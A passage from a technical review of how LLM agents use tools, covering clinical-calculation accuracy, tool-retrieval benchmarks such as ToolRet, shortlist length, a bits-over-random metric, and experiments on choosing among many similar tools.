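AgentMD calls existing functions, but an agent can instead write the whole calculation anew for each patient. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of help: retrieved text, a code interpreter and task-specific calculators. According to Ahn's 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, the task-specific calculators did best, cutting wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on Meta's LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on GPT.

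This is probably because the other two methods each solve only part of the problem. The language model still has to do the arithmetic after retrieving text that contains the formula, and it may give an interpreter the wrong formula.

A later experiment supplied the formula and still found errors in the code. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) gave two older open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the formula and the correct input values, so the models only had to write a Python program. The test was MedCalc-Bench Verified, a corrected version of a common benchmark, with 1,100 cases and 55 calculators. A hand-written library covered 440 of the cases and got them all right. On those cases, the smaller model's programs were right 84.2% of the time and the larger model's 98.6%.

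Over all 1,100 cases, the larger model produced far fewer visible failures, but its silent errors fell much less:

| Model | Correct | No valid answer | Wrong answer | Wrong share of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3% | 6.7% | 18.0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.5% | 0.7% | 8.8% | 9% |

The remaining mistakes included invented unit conversions for values already in the right unit. In scores with several bands, the code sometimes put a value one band too high or too low. Accuracy depended far more on having the formula and the inputs than on whether the models used code for the arithmetic. When the models had to recall the formula and find the values in the note themselves, accuracy fell to 28.0% and 44.7%.

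The hand-written library returned no answer for the other 660 cases because it had no function for them. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues therefore recommend using a checked library where one exists, running generated code elsewhere, and giving no answer when neither is trustworthy.

### Newer models as toolmakers

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) tested a design closer to AgentMD's with much newer models. GPT-5.5 wrote one tool for each of the same 55 calculators, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, extracted the inputs from the patient notes. The system answered 86.73% of the 1,100 cases correctly. This score isn't directly comparable with AgentMD's 87.7%, because this test has no multiple-choice options and doesn't require choosing from a large library.

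The system tested its tools more strictly than GPT-4 did when it reviewed its own drafts. It looked up the rules for each calculator online, ran the new tool on eight examples with known answers and sent any failures back to GPT-5.5 for up to four rounds of repair. Zhong and colleagues then tested each set of tools with the correct inputs, so that mistakes in reading the notes would not count against the code.

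| Model that wrote the tools | Lookup and repair | Runtime errors | Tool correct, given the right inputs | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 0 | 74.45% | 73.27% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Yes | 21 | 84.45% | 76.18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | 4 | 89.00% | 82.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0 | 94.91% | 86.73% |

The first row is the clearest example of silent miscalculation in these studies. The tools that GPT-5.5 wrote without lookup or repair never crashed, but gave a wrong result in about a quarter of cases, even with perfect inputs. The tools from Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes crashed, but were more accurate because they had been through lookup and repair.

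Lookup and repair together raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5's tools by 20 points, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The eight random examples in the repair step can't cover every branch of a calculator. One faulty tool that got through was a converter for steroid doses, which identified the drug roughly like this:

```python
if "cortisone" in name:
    return "cortisone"
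elif "hydrocortisone" in name:
    return "hydrocortisone"
```

The word "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", so the first test always succeeds and the code never reaches the second. For 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, the tool used the conversion for cortisone and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone. The right answer was 6.029 mg, so the dose was 19% too low. The extraction model had read the drug, the amount and the route correctly.

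Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of the system's 146 wrong answers to extraction and 66 to the tools. In one HEART score calculation, the patient was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but the note did not list high cholesterol as a diagnosis. The extraction model recorded that the patient did not have it, so the tool returned 4 instead of 5.

A system can reach this level without building its tools in advance. Zhong and colleagues cite a result of 86.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote and ran Python for each case, and they don't consider the half-point difference meaningful.

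### When the request does not name the calculator

MedCalc-Bench tells the system which calculation to do, removing most of the difficulty of choosing a tool. Zhao, Hou and colleagues measured how much this helps in *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), using a library of 77 calculators and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They scored selection by F1, which falls when the agent misses a needed calculator or adds one that isn't needed. The score was 99.6 out of 100 when the request named a single calculator, but 60.0 when the request stated only a clinical goal, such as assessing the risks of stroke and bleeding, and the patient needed several calculators.

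The main source of error changed as well:

| Error | One calculator, named | Several calculators, only the goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Search missed a calculator | 7 | 321 |
| Model chose wrongly | 0 | 460 |
| Model chose too many | 0 | 102 |
| Wrong value, unit or category in the inputs | 929 | 237 |

Over 99% of the errors were in the inputs when the request named a calculator, but 79% were in search and selection when it stated only a goal. A benchmark that names the calculator will therefore make input extraction look like the main problem, even if it isn't in real use. Zhao and colleagues made the requests vaguer and also required several calculators, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed to the shift.

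Stronger models also struggled with vague requests. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) tested 23 models with access to a hospital database, web search and Python, but no ready-made calculator tools. The models had to work out from the clinical situation which calculators were relevant. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, selected 66.7% of the needed calculators on average. It produced a final answer for all 118 tasks, but only 33.9% of its calculated results were correct.

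The model ran Python about four times per task but averaged fewer than one web search per ten tasks, so it seems to have written most formulas from memory. GPT-5 averaged 0.06 Python calls per task and got 26.7% of its results right. It ran no code in nearly all of its tasks, so Python could not have raised an exception in them.

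## Benchmarks of the search step and of shortlist length

Zhao and colleagues' agent often failed to find the calculator a request needed when the request did not name it, even in a library of 77. Most tool libraries are far larger. Benchmarks of the search step test search separately from the rest of the agent. Researchers list the tools each request needs, run the search, and check whether those tools are on the shortlist.

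### ToolRet

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolRet, a benchmark that merges 34 existing datasets of tool-use tasks. It has 7,615 requests and a single library of 43,215 tools, 36,978 of which are web services. The rest are code functions and tools described in ordinary prose.

Their main score is nDCG@10. Each right tool at rank `r` adds `1/log2(r + 1)`, and the score is the total for the first ten results divided by the highest possible total. If a request needs one tool, the score is 1 when that tool comes first, 0.5 when it comes third, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it comes later. The table uses a scale of 0 to 100.

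| Search method | nDCG@10, request only | nDCG@10, with added instruction | Completeness@10, request only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 22.32 | 36.46 | 22.19 |
| bge-large | 23.02 | 38.49 | 22.85 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 28.96 | 45.96 | 26.04 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 33.83 | 42.71 | 32.12 |
| NV-Embed-v1, reordered by MonoT5 | 28.92 | 30.83 | 28.09 |
| NV-Embed-v1, reordered by GPT-3.5 | 30.75 | 38.77 | 31.01 |
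| NV-Embed-v1, reordered by bge-reranker-v2-gemma | 35.51 | 47.52 | 34.14 |

On ToolRet, NV-Embed-v1 was the best embedding model for plain requests, but it put every needed tool in the top ten for only about 32% of them. Models that search documents well tend to do better on ToolRet (the correlation is 0.79), but they score lower on it than on document search.

One reason is that requests and tool descriptions have few words in common. Shi and colleagues measured this with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score was 0.06 on ToolRet and 0.11 to 0.34 on document-search benchmarks. A keyword search therefore has few words to match, and an embedding model has to match the user's goal to the kind of tool that would serve it.

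Adding an instruction to each request helped every embedding model a lot. For a request to transcribe audio, the instruction is to find tools that turn audio into accurate text. Shi and colleagues credit the models' ability to follow instructions, but BM25, which can't follow instructions, gained 14 points while NV-Embed-v1 gained 9. GPT-4o was shown the right tools when it wrote the instructions, so much of the gain probably comes from words that the instruction shares with the tool's description. A real agent doesn't know the right tool in advance, so the scores with instructions are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of real performance, although a model that writes its own search phrases might get part of the benefit.

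Rerankers did surprisingly badly. A reranker is a second model that reads the request together with each search result and reorders the results. MonoT5, which was trained on ordinary web searches, lowered the score from 33.83 to 28.92. GPT-3.5 also made the order worse, and the best reranker added less than two points. GPT-3.5 is very old as of December 2026, so its result is weak evidence about current models. Developers should still test a reranker on tool searches before adding one.

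Poor searches also reduce the number of tasks that agents finish. ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use web services, includes about ten hand-picked tools for each task. On one group of these tasks, GPT-3.5's pass rate was 62.0% with the hand-picked tools and 50.6% with tools that bge-large found.

Shi and colleagues then built a training set of more than 200,000 examples. Each one pairs a request with its right tools and ten wrong tools that NV-Embed-v1 had ranked highly. Embedding models trained on these examples to rank the right tools above the wrong ones scored much higher on ToolRet. They also raised the pass rates of GPT-3.5 and ToolLlama, an older model specialised in tool use, by 10% to 20%.

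### When several tools are right

Some of the low scores could be due to incomplete lists of right tools. ToolRet merges tools from many datasets, but each request's list of right tools comes only from its original dataset. If another dataset contains an equally good tool, the search gets no credit for returning it. Shi and colleagues reply that similar tools often differ in ways that matter. If a user asks for news in Chinese, for example, a search tool with a language setting is better than one without.

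*Toollery* (Tian and Guan, 2026) lists failures of its own tool search on other benchmarks. In one, a user wanted flight prices from New York to New Delhi. The search returned two flight-search tools, but the benchmark accepted only a general web-search tool, so the label looks wrong. Another request was to fix build errors in a Java project. The search returned general debugging skills instead of three skills for Maven, a program that builds Java projects, which is closer to a real miss.

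Some of ToolRet's labels are also broken. Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari (2026), in *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, traced 500 of its requests to a faulty source. For these requests, 287 of the tools marked as correct were missing from the library, and all methods scored near zero. Leaving these requests out raised every method's score by only about two points, so they don't explain the low results.

Task completion is a better measure of how often a substitute tool would work. GPT-3.5's pass rate fell by 11.4 points, which suggests that many missed tools had no good substitute on the shortlist. But Shi and colleagues describe the pass rate as a measure of whether the model calls the target tools, so a good substitute might not count there either. Zhang's agent provides stronger evidence, because it nearly always failed in the simulated apps when its shortlist lacked a labelled tool. Substitutes must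 therefore have been rare there. They are probably more common in ToolRet, which has thousands of web services from overlapping collections, but measuring how common would require trying the rejected tools on a sample of requests.

### Why the search misses

Keyword search can miss the right tool because users describe what they want, while developers describe what the tool does. In an example from Sorathiya and colleagues, a user asks for a tool that analyses emotions over the phone to judge customer satisfaction for a Russian telecom company. The right tool is a model that recognises emotion in Russian speech. BM25 misses it because the request shares no keywords with its name, and the system picks a general customer-satisfaction scorer instead. The scorer would run and return a number, and the user would have no sign that it hadn't analysed the callers' voices.

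Sorathiya and colleagues measured what share of failures came from the search step. Their system uses BM25 to find 15 tools, then has Nova Micro, a small model from Amazon, rank them. In a sample of 100 requests on a version of ToolRet with 7,278 tools, the 15 tools included a correct one for about 56% of requests. Nova Micro ranked a correct tool first in about 70% of those cases, so the overall success rate was about 39%. Across all 7,961 requests, 68% of failures happened because BM25 did not find a correct tool.

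Replacing Nova Micro with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 in the ranking step therefore raised success by only three points, to 41.9%. Switching from BM25 to a modern embedding model raised the share of requests with a right tool in the top 15 from 54.9% to 62.5%, but overall success rose by less than a point, evidently because the tools that only the embedding search found were harder to recognise as right.

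Search can also find one of the tools a request needs but miss most of the others, and a score that counts one right tool as a success doesn't measure this. On a benchmark of everyday apps, BM25 put at least one right tool in the top 15 for 95% of requests, but the top 15 contained only 26% of the tools the requests needed. One request, to like and comment on every Venmo payment from coworkers, takes nine tools.

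### A search that works on only one style of request

Training a search model on real requests can make its results worse. In *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) trained the embedding model BGE-M3 on 1,100 ToolRet requests in the style of ToolBench, which tend to be long descriptions of a task. They then tested it on requests from other parts of ToolRet, with the same tool library. The table gives the share of requests with at least one right tool in the top 20.

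| Source of the requests | Trained on ToolBench style only | Same model after 20 examples from the source | Trained on all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 91.8% | – | 87.3% |
| APIGen | 0.7% | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| ToolACE | 0.0% | 77.1% | 81.7% |

Liu and colleagues call this source-style collapse. On a mixed set of 4,996 requests, the trained model found a correct tool for 22.3%, compared with 73.7% for BGE-M3 before training. The developer would have been much better off not training the model, but would have seen a large improvement when testing it on ToolBench requests.

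The model seems to have learned how one dataset matches requests to tools and applied the same pattern where it didn't fit. A lack of shared words can't explain the collapse, because APIGen requests share more words with their right tools than ToolBench requests do, and BM25 found a right tool for 75.0% of them. The collapse also remained after Liu and colleagues rewrote every tool description in a uniform format. The failure is silent because the search still returns 20 tools every time.

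To detect it, Liu and colleagues compare the words in a batch of new requests with those in the training requests, giving rare words more weight. If the two sets differ too much, the system switches to a model trained on all the sources. This raised the share from 22.3% to 86.1%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the second model, since using it for every request gives 85.2%. The word comparison is still useful as a warning, because it correctly predicted whether the narrow model would collapse for 15 of the 19 sources.

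These results suggest that the gains from Shi and colleagues' training set may be smaller for requests in an unfamiliar style. Its examples come from ToolBench, ToolACE and APIGen, which all supply requests to ToolRet too. Sorathiya and colleagues tested an embedding model that its developers had trained on ToolBench. On the full mixture, it found a right tool in the top 15 for 60.8% of requests, slightly below the 62.5% for a general-purpose model.

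Training on examples that match the target requests can help a search model. After training on ToolRet's own requests, BGE-M3 beat Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a much larger 2025 model that had not been trained on them. Twenty examples were enough to correct the narrow model's poor results on APIGen, which suggests that a developer could fix such a search with a few logged failures.

### Near-duplicates, richer descriptions and merged tools

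As a library grows, more tools compete for the same few places on the shortlist. *Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion?* (2026) measures this crowding by counting collisions, which are pairs of tools whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 (a value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction). It tests using a language model to expand each tool's description and add questions that a user might ask. Collisions fell by 41.9%, and recall@10 rose from 0.288 to 0.403, so the top ten results still missed about 60% of the needed tools. The longer descriptions can also make it harder for the model to choose a tool.

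Whether enrichment is worthwhile depends on how good the descriptions already are. Sorathiya and colleagues shortened the descriptions of 1,000 ToolRet tools, then had a language model enrich the shortened text. The table shows how often their system ranked a correct tool first across 1,252 requests.

| Text left for each tool | Without enrichment | With enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | 72.0% | 77.8% |
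| Name and first sentence | 68.5% | 77.6% |
| Name only | 8.5% | 34.1% |

One good sentence was almost as useful to the language model as the full description. When given only a tool's name, the model left the summary blank for 867 of the 1,000 tools. Leaving it blank is much safer than guessing, because a made-up description could lead an agent to the wrong tool. In other tests, where the descriptions were already detailed, enrichment barely changed the score on ToolRet and lowered it by 4.4 points on a library of MCP skills.

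Enrichment can't do much for tools that really overlap, but the developer can merge them. *ToolLibGen* (2025) starts from an extreme case, where a language model writes new tools for each of 103,000 maths questions. This produces about 175,000 tools, and many have similar names but do different things. For example, one tool called `get_root` might solve quadratic equations, while another with the same name solves trigonometric equations. As the number of questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, the search found the right tool less and less often.

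To fix this, a language model first sorts the tools into narrow topics. A second model rewrites each topic's tools as a few general ones, and a third tries the original questions with the new tools and sends back anything that no longer works. This check is needed because the rewriting model often left out functions when it had only one pass. The maths library shrank from 175,000 tools to 8,900, and the search stayed accurate as the number of questions grew.

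For one question about an unfair die, searching the unmerged library returned a related tool that didn't help, while searching the merged library returned a general tool for binomial probabilities that covered the question. On new questions in science, maths and medicine, GPT-4.1 averaged 57.1% with no tools, 57.2% with the unmerged tools and 60.6% with the merged ones. So the large unmerged library gave almost no benefit on new questions, even though each tool in it had helped to answer at least one old question.

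Merging tools into a more general one adds inputs to specify which case applies. This moves some of the difficulty from choosing the tool to filling in its inputs, where a mistake may not raise an exception. Merging CURB-65 with CRB65 would also be a poor idea, because the same score means a different risk on each.

### Why Toollery's scores are so much higher

Toollery is another form of enrichment. For each tool, a language model writes three requests that a user might make, and the search compares the real request with these and with the tool's description. The model then tries to pick the right tool for each invented request from among nine, and Toollery drops the requests for which it picks the wrong one. This cost about $170 for a library of roughly 79,000 skills, which are packages of instructions for an agent.

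On that library, Toollery reached a recall@10 of 0.942. In ToolRet, a library about half the size, the best embedding model without instructions scored between 0.39 and 0.46 on the three types of tool. Tian and Guan's other tests show that scores depend heavily on the requests, so Toollery's result does not mean that it has solved the problem. All the figures in the table use BM25.

| Test | Tools or skills | Requests | Recall@10, descriptions only | Recall@10, Toollery | Completeness@10, Toollery |
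|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRouter | about 79,000 | 75 | 0.571 | 0.942 | 0.853 |
| BFCL, user-contributed requests | 457 | 1,053 | 0.931 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| Car cockpit | 220 | 3,396 | 0.545 | 0.684 | 0.381 |

SkillRouter is an easier benchmark than ToolRet. A BM25 search of its skill descriptions scores 51 on nDCG@10, while the best embedding model on ToolRet's plain requests scores 34. The skill descriptions average roughly 550 tokens, compared with 175 for a ToolRet tool, which gives the search more text to match. SkillRouter's results are also imprecise because it has only 75 requests. The 44-point gain in completeness has a 95% confidence interval from 34 to 55 points.

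The cockpit test is the most realistic of the three. Its requests come from real users of a car's control system, and each needs two or three tools. Although the library has only 220 tools, the top ten search results with Toollery contained all the needed tools for just 38% of requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then chose exactly the right set for 26.8% of requests, up from 16.3% without the invented requests.

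The size of a library is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to search. The difficulty depends more on how many tools each request needs and how closely its wording matches the tool descriptions. To find out how well a search will work, developers have to test it on requests from their own users.

### How long the shortlist should be

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but each extra tool takes up tokens and gives the model another chance to choose wrongly. Most of the gain in recall comes from the first few tools. On the BFCL requests in the table above, Toollery's recall rose from 0.700 with one tool to 0.911 with five and 0.942 with ten. Going from 10 tools to 50 added less than 0.04 and lengthened the shortlist from about 2,000 tokens to 9,700.

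Beyond some length, extending the shortlist does more harm than good. When Liu and colleagues lengthened theirs from 10 tools to 50, the share of requests with a correct tool on it rose from 69.4% to 83.9%. But the share for which their small ranking model put a correct tool first was highest at 20 tools and then fell, because the model ranked some of the extra tools above correct ones that had been first.

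Sorathiya and colleagues compared their search with the longest possible shortlist, the whole library, on libraries of 10 to 7,278 tools. When Nova Micro was given every tool, it chose a correct one for 85% of requests in the smallest library and 12% in the largest. With search, it did so for 81% in the smallest and 39% in the largest. Showing every tool worked better than search up to about 500 tools.

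The drop to 12% is partly an artefact of the experiment. Above 5,000 tools, the list no longer fitted in the space allowed, and the program cut it off in alphabetical order, removing 4,023 of the 7,278 tools without warning. A model with a larger context window would do better, and a stronger model might choose better, so 500 tools is not a general limit.

### Bits-over-random

A search that shows 100 tools will find the right one more often than a search that shows three, but a random choice of tools would too. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a score that takes this into account:

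```
bits-over-random = log2(observed success / random success)
```

Success means that at least one right tool is on the shortlist. For a library of `N` tools with `R` right ones, a random shortlist of `K` tools succeeds with probability

```
1 - (ways to choose K tools from the N - R wrong ones) / (ways to choose K tools from all N)
```

With one right tool, this is just `K/N`. Each extra bit means that the search is twice as good compared with chance.

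If a library has 500 tools and only one is right, a random shortlist of three contains it with probability 3/500, or 0.006, and a random shortlist of 100 contains it with probability 0.2. A perfect search would therefore score `log2(1/0.006)`, or 7.4 bits, with three tools and `log2(1/0.2)`, or 2.3 bits, with 100. A real search that found the tool 80% of the time with three places and 95% of the time with 100 would score 7.1 bits and 2.2 bits. Its score would be almost five bits lower with the longer list, even though it would find the tool more often.

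Doubling the length of a list lowers the score by about one bit unless the success rate also rises. The success rate would have to double to keep the score the same, which is impossible once it is above 50%.

When several tools suit a task, a random shortlist is more likely to include one of them, so chance is harder to beat. Repantis and colleagues use Anthropic's example of 58 tools and assume that four suit the task. Even a perfect search then scores at most about 1.7 bits with a shortlist of five and 0.3 bits with 20. If the agent sees all 58, the score is zero, because a random selection of 58 would also contain the right tools.

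They link this zero to Anthropic's observation that models often choose wrong tools. But a score of zero only means that the search didn't narrow the list. The formula doesn't measure the model's choice, so the model might still choose perfectly from the 58, or badly from a high-scoring list of five. The formula also gives full credit for one right tool, even if the task needs all four.

### Adaptive shortlists with Claude Sonnet 4.6

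The same score can help a program decide how many tools to show. In experiments from May 2026, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*) trained a small program that goes down the search results one at a time and decides after each whether to stop. If the list contains the right tool when the program stops, the reward is the score for that success, in bits; otherwise it is zero. Finding the right tool in a shorter list brings a larger reward, so the program learns to stop early when the search scores suggest an easy request and to continue when they don't.

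They tested the resulting lists on 120 requests with 370 functions from BFCL, using BM25 to search and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose a function. The last column gives bits-over-random, calculated from their figures.

| Shortlist | Average length | Right tool shown | Right choice, if shown | Right choice overall | Bits-over-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top result only | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 7.9 |
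| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | about 7.0 |
| Always five | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 6.0 |

When the right tool was on the list, Sonnet 4.6 chose it 93.1% of the time from adaptive lists and 87.1% of the time from lists of five. But the adaptive lists left out the right tool more often, and the lists of five came out ahead overall by two requests out of 120, which is too small a difference to show that either is better. Ranking the three options by bits-over-random reverses their order in the overall results.

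The comparison of 93.1% with 87.1% also overstates how much the extra tools confused the model, because the two figures cover different requests. Adaptive lists tend to omit the right tool on harder requests, and their figure excludes those requests. The search ranked the right tool first for 78 requests, so every method showed it. On these, Sonnet 4.6 was right 96.2% of the time with adaptive lists and 94.9% with five tools, a difference of one request.

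For another 23 requests, the search ranked the right tool second to fifth. Lists of five always included it, and the model chose it 60.9% of the time. Adaptive lists included it for 62.3% of the requests, and the model chose it in 76.8% of those cases, so it chose the right tool for only 48% of the requests overall. Leaving tools out made the choice easier, but it removed the right tool often enough to lower overall accuracy on these requests.

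An adaptive list has an advantage when the search ranks the right tool lower. Repantis and colleagues also tested requests from ToolBench, giving the program 50 candidates that always included the right tool. When the search had ranked that tool between 6th and 20th, the adaptive lists included it for 16.7% of requests, while lists of five could never include it. Over all the requests, lists of five still did better, at 64.7% against 61.9%.

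The program also depends on the quality of the search scores. On the MetaTool benchmark, where the right tool for requests about time dilation is named `reflect_notes`, BM25 ranked the right tool first for only 33% of requests, so the program showed an average of 81 of the 100 candidates. With an embedding search, which ranked the right tool first for about 60% of requests, it showed two or three.

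For a request that needs one tool, a fixed list of five, Anthropic's default, is hard to beat on this evidence. Requests that need several tools call for a longer list or separate searches. In either case, the agent should be able to search again. The test with Sonnet 4.6 didn't allow that and required the model to choose exactly one tool, so it always picked a wrong tool when the right one was missing from the list. That happened for 16% of requests with lists of five and 23% with adaptive lists.

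## Experiments on choosing among many similar tools

Models tend to choose worse from a longer shortlist, but a longer list usually contains both more tools and more tools that resemble the right one. Developers need to know which of these causes the wrong choices. Showing fewer tools will help if the cause is the number of tools, but if the cause is similarity, developers have to merge or rename the similar tools, because a short list of them is not much easier to choose from.

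Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, derive a formula for the search step that contains both causes. Let `F` be the chance that a random wrong tool scores lower than the right one. If the scores are independent, the right tool comes first in a library of `N` tools with probability

```
F^(N - 1)
```

(The full version averages this over the right tool's possible scores.) The number of tools is in the exponent, and similarity lowers `F`. With `F` = 0.999, the right tool comes first 91% of the time among 100 tools and 37% of the time among 1,000. If the library of 100 gains two near-copies of the right tool, each with an even chance of outscoring it, the 91% falls to about 23%, a larger drop than adding 900 ordinary tools causes.

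### Separating number from similarity

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested this kind of choice on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The models chose among skills instead of tools, but the task was the same. They had to read a list of names and one-line descriptions and return the skill that fit the request.

In the main test, the list grew from 5 skills to 200. Accuracy was above 90% with 20 skills and about 20% with 200. Li compares this drop to the limits of human working memory and estimates that accuracy halves at 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini.

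The design can't show that the number of skills listed was the cause. Li drew the lists at random from a pool of 200 skills, five in each of 40 categories, so a longer list also contained more skills from the same category as the right one. The table compares the curve that Li fitted to GPT-4o-mini's results with the expected score of a model that always finds the right category and then guesses among the skills listed from it.

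| Skills on the list | Li's fitted curve | Right category, then a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The columns are close enough that confusion within categories could explain most of the decline, even if there is no limit on how many skills a model can handle.

Li's next test kept the list at 20 skills and varied how similar they were. With 20 distinct skills, both models chose correctly every time. With ten pairs of similar skills, such as `calculate_sum` and `compute_average`, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. On a list of ten skills with two competitors each, GPT-4o, the stronger model, was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

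Li never tested more than 20 distinct skills, so this result doesn't rule out that the number of skills affects accuracy. Another of Li's experiments suggests that it does. The list in that experiment consisted of groups of three near-synonyms and grew from 12 skills to 120. The right skill always had exactly two near-synonyms, yet accuracy dropped sharply beyond 30 skills. With 60 or more, it was about 45% for GPT-4o-mini and 63% for GPT-4o.

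Li then had the model pick a group first, and then one of the group's three skills. Scores rose to about 84% for GPT-4o-mini and about 72% for GPT-4o. The last step still included both near-synonyms of the correct skill, so the gain must have come from removing the other skills. The absolute scores mean little, because the test counted only one skill as right even among near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers". The new groups may also have resembled the old ones a little. Still, a long list seems to make similar skills harder to tell apart, especially for a weaker model.

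The length of a skill's instructions made little difference to accuracy. Li added instructions of about 30, 100 or 300 tokens to every skill, in lists of 10 to 150 skills, and the three accuracy curves largely overlapped.

The search step shows the same two effects more clearly. Ng, in *Your agent can't find the tool it needs*, rebuilt the BM25 version of Anthropic's tool search and ran 1,100 ToolRet requests through it. A search counted as a success if any right tool was in the top five. As Ng added random tools, the success rate fell from 93% with 100 tools to 80% with 1,000 and 57% with 10,000. Ng then kept the library at 1,000 tools and replaced the random ones with near-duplicates of the right tool. This cut the rate from 79% to 52%, a slightly larger drop than the one from expanding the library from 1,000 to 10,000 tools. With BGE-large, a good embedding model, near-duplicates cut the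 rate by about as much, from 91% to 65%.

Near-duplicates are common in real libraries. Ng compared only the wording of the tools in ToolRet's collection of web services and found that 39% had a near-duplicate. For example, three of them fetch climate-change news from different versions of the same service.

Adding tools to a library can lower accuracy even if the model is shown no more tools than before. Lu and colleagues had agents solve science problems with libraries of 100 to 500 small functions, and the search gave the model only the top three for each step. The larger libraries did not reliably raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are old, but extra tools can crowd the search results whichever model reads them.

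### Adding distractors to whole tasks

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that varies the number of tools in more realistic tasks. It uses simulated apps for messaging, shopping, flights, shares and other uses, with just over 300 tools in total. Each of the 47 tasks requires several tools, and a program checks whether the apps end up in the right state.

The researchers gave four models the tools for each task and added distractors until each model saw the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed noticeably fewer tasks when the list exceeded 300 tools, while the performance of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 declined little. The distractors come from the same collection of apps, so the experiment varies the number of tools without controlling how similar they are. The results are good evidence that newer models can handle a few hundred tools, but they do little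 to explain why older ones couldn't.

Replacing the full list with a search made things much worse:

| What the model saw | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of the tools | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Top 30 search results | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Top 60 search results | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Results of its own searches | 36.9% | 25.5% |

The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is small and old, so a better search would probably narrow the gap. But some of the needed tools are hard to find from the request alone. To send a message, an agent may first have to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact, and none of this is in the request. The full list contains those tools, but it takes up about 30,000 tokens. The model reads it again at every step, which adds up to roughly 360,000 tokens for a typical task.

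The newest results are from *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, October 2026), which tested three recent models on 75 retail tasks from the PlanBench-XL benchmark. Each task needs a chain of at least five tool calls. In one condition, the models received only the right tools, about 13 per task. In the other, they also received about 40 "blockers", which are variants of the right tools.

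| Model | Right tools only | With blockers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 96% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 100% | 92% |

Two of the models did only slightly worse, but GPT-6 Luna failed 21 more of the 75 tasks. The problem therefore remains, and its severity depends heavily on the model.

The blockers change several things at once. They quadruple the length of the list and add look-alikes, and the benchmark's blocker conditions also include tools that fail or return misleading data. GPT-6 Luna also failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong tool. It failed 18 tasks when it had only the right tools, and in 15 of those it gave up early after concluding that no available tool could complete the chain.

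### A shorter list can also do worse

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, compared six ways of deciding which tools to show a model. Their benchmark, published in June 2026, has 100 invented tools and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. They tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two of Amazon's Nova 2 models.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong choices per task |
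|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Top 10 by keyword | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Top 5 by keyword | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| All with their inputs available | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| All on a planned route to the goal | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next one on that route | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The strong results in the last two rows come mostly from the filter, which does most of the tool selection for the model. Each tool comes with a list of the facts it needs and the facts it produces, and each task comes with a formal goal. A program uses these to find the shortest sequence of tool calls that reaches the goal. To move a dentist appointment, for example, the agent must search for the event to get its ID and then update the event. In the last row, the model sees only one tool per step and just fills in the inputs, so the result can't show that a model chooses better from a short list. It does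 show that planning works when someone has described every tool and goal correctly.

The models did worse with the keyword lists than with the full list, probably because the keyword lists often left out the right tool. In the fourth row, the models also did worse with about six tools than with 100, but a missing tool can't be the reason there. The right next tool always has its inputs available, so it was always on the list.

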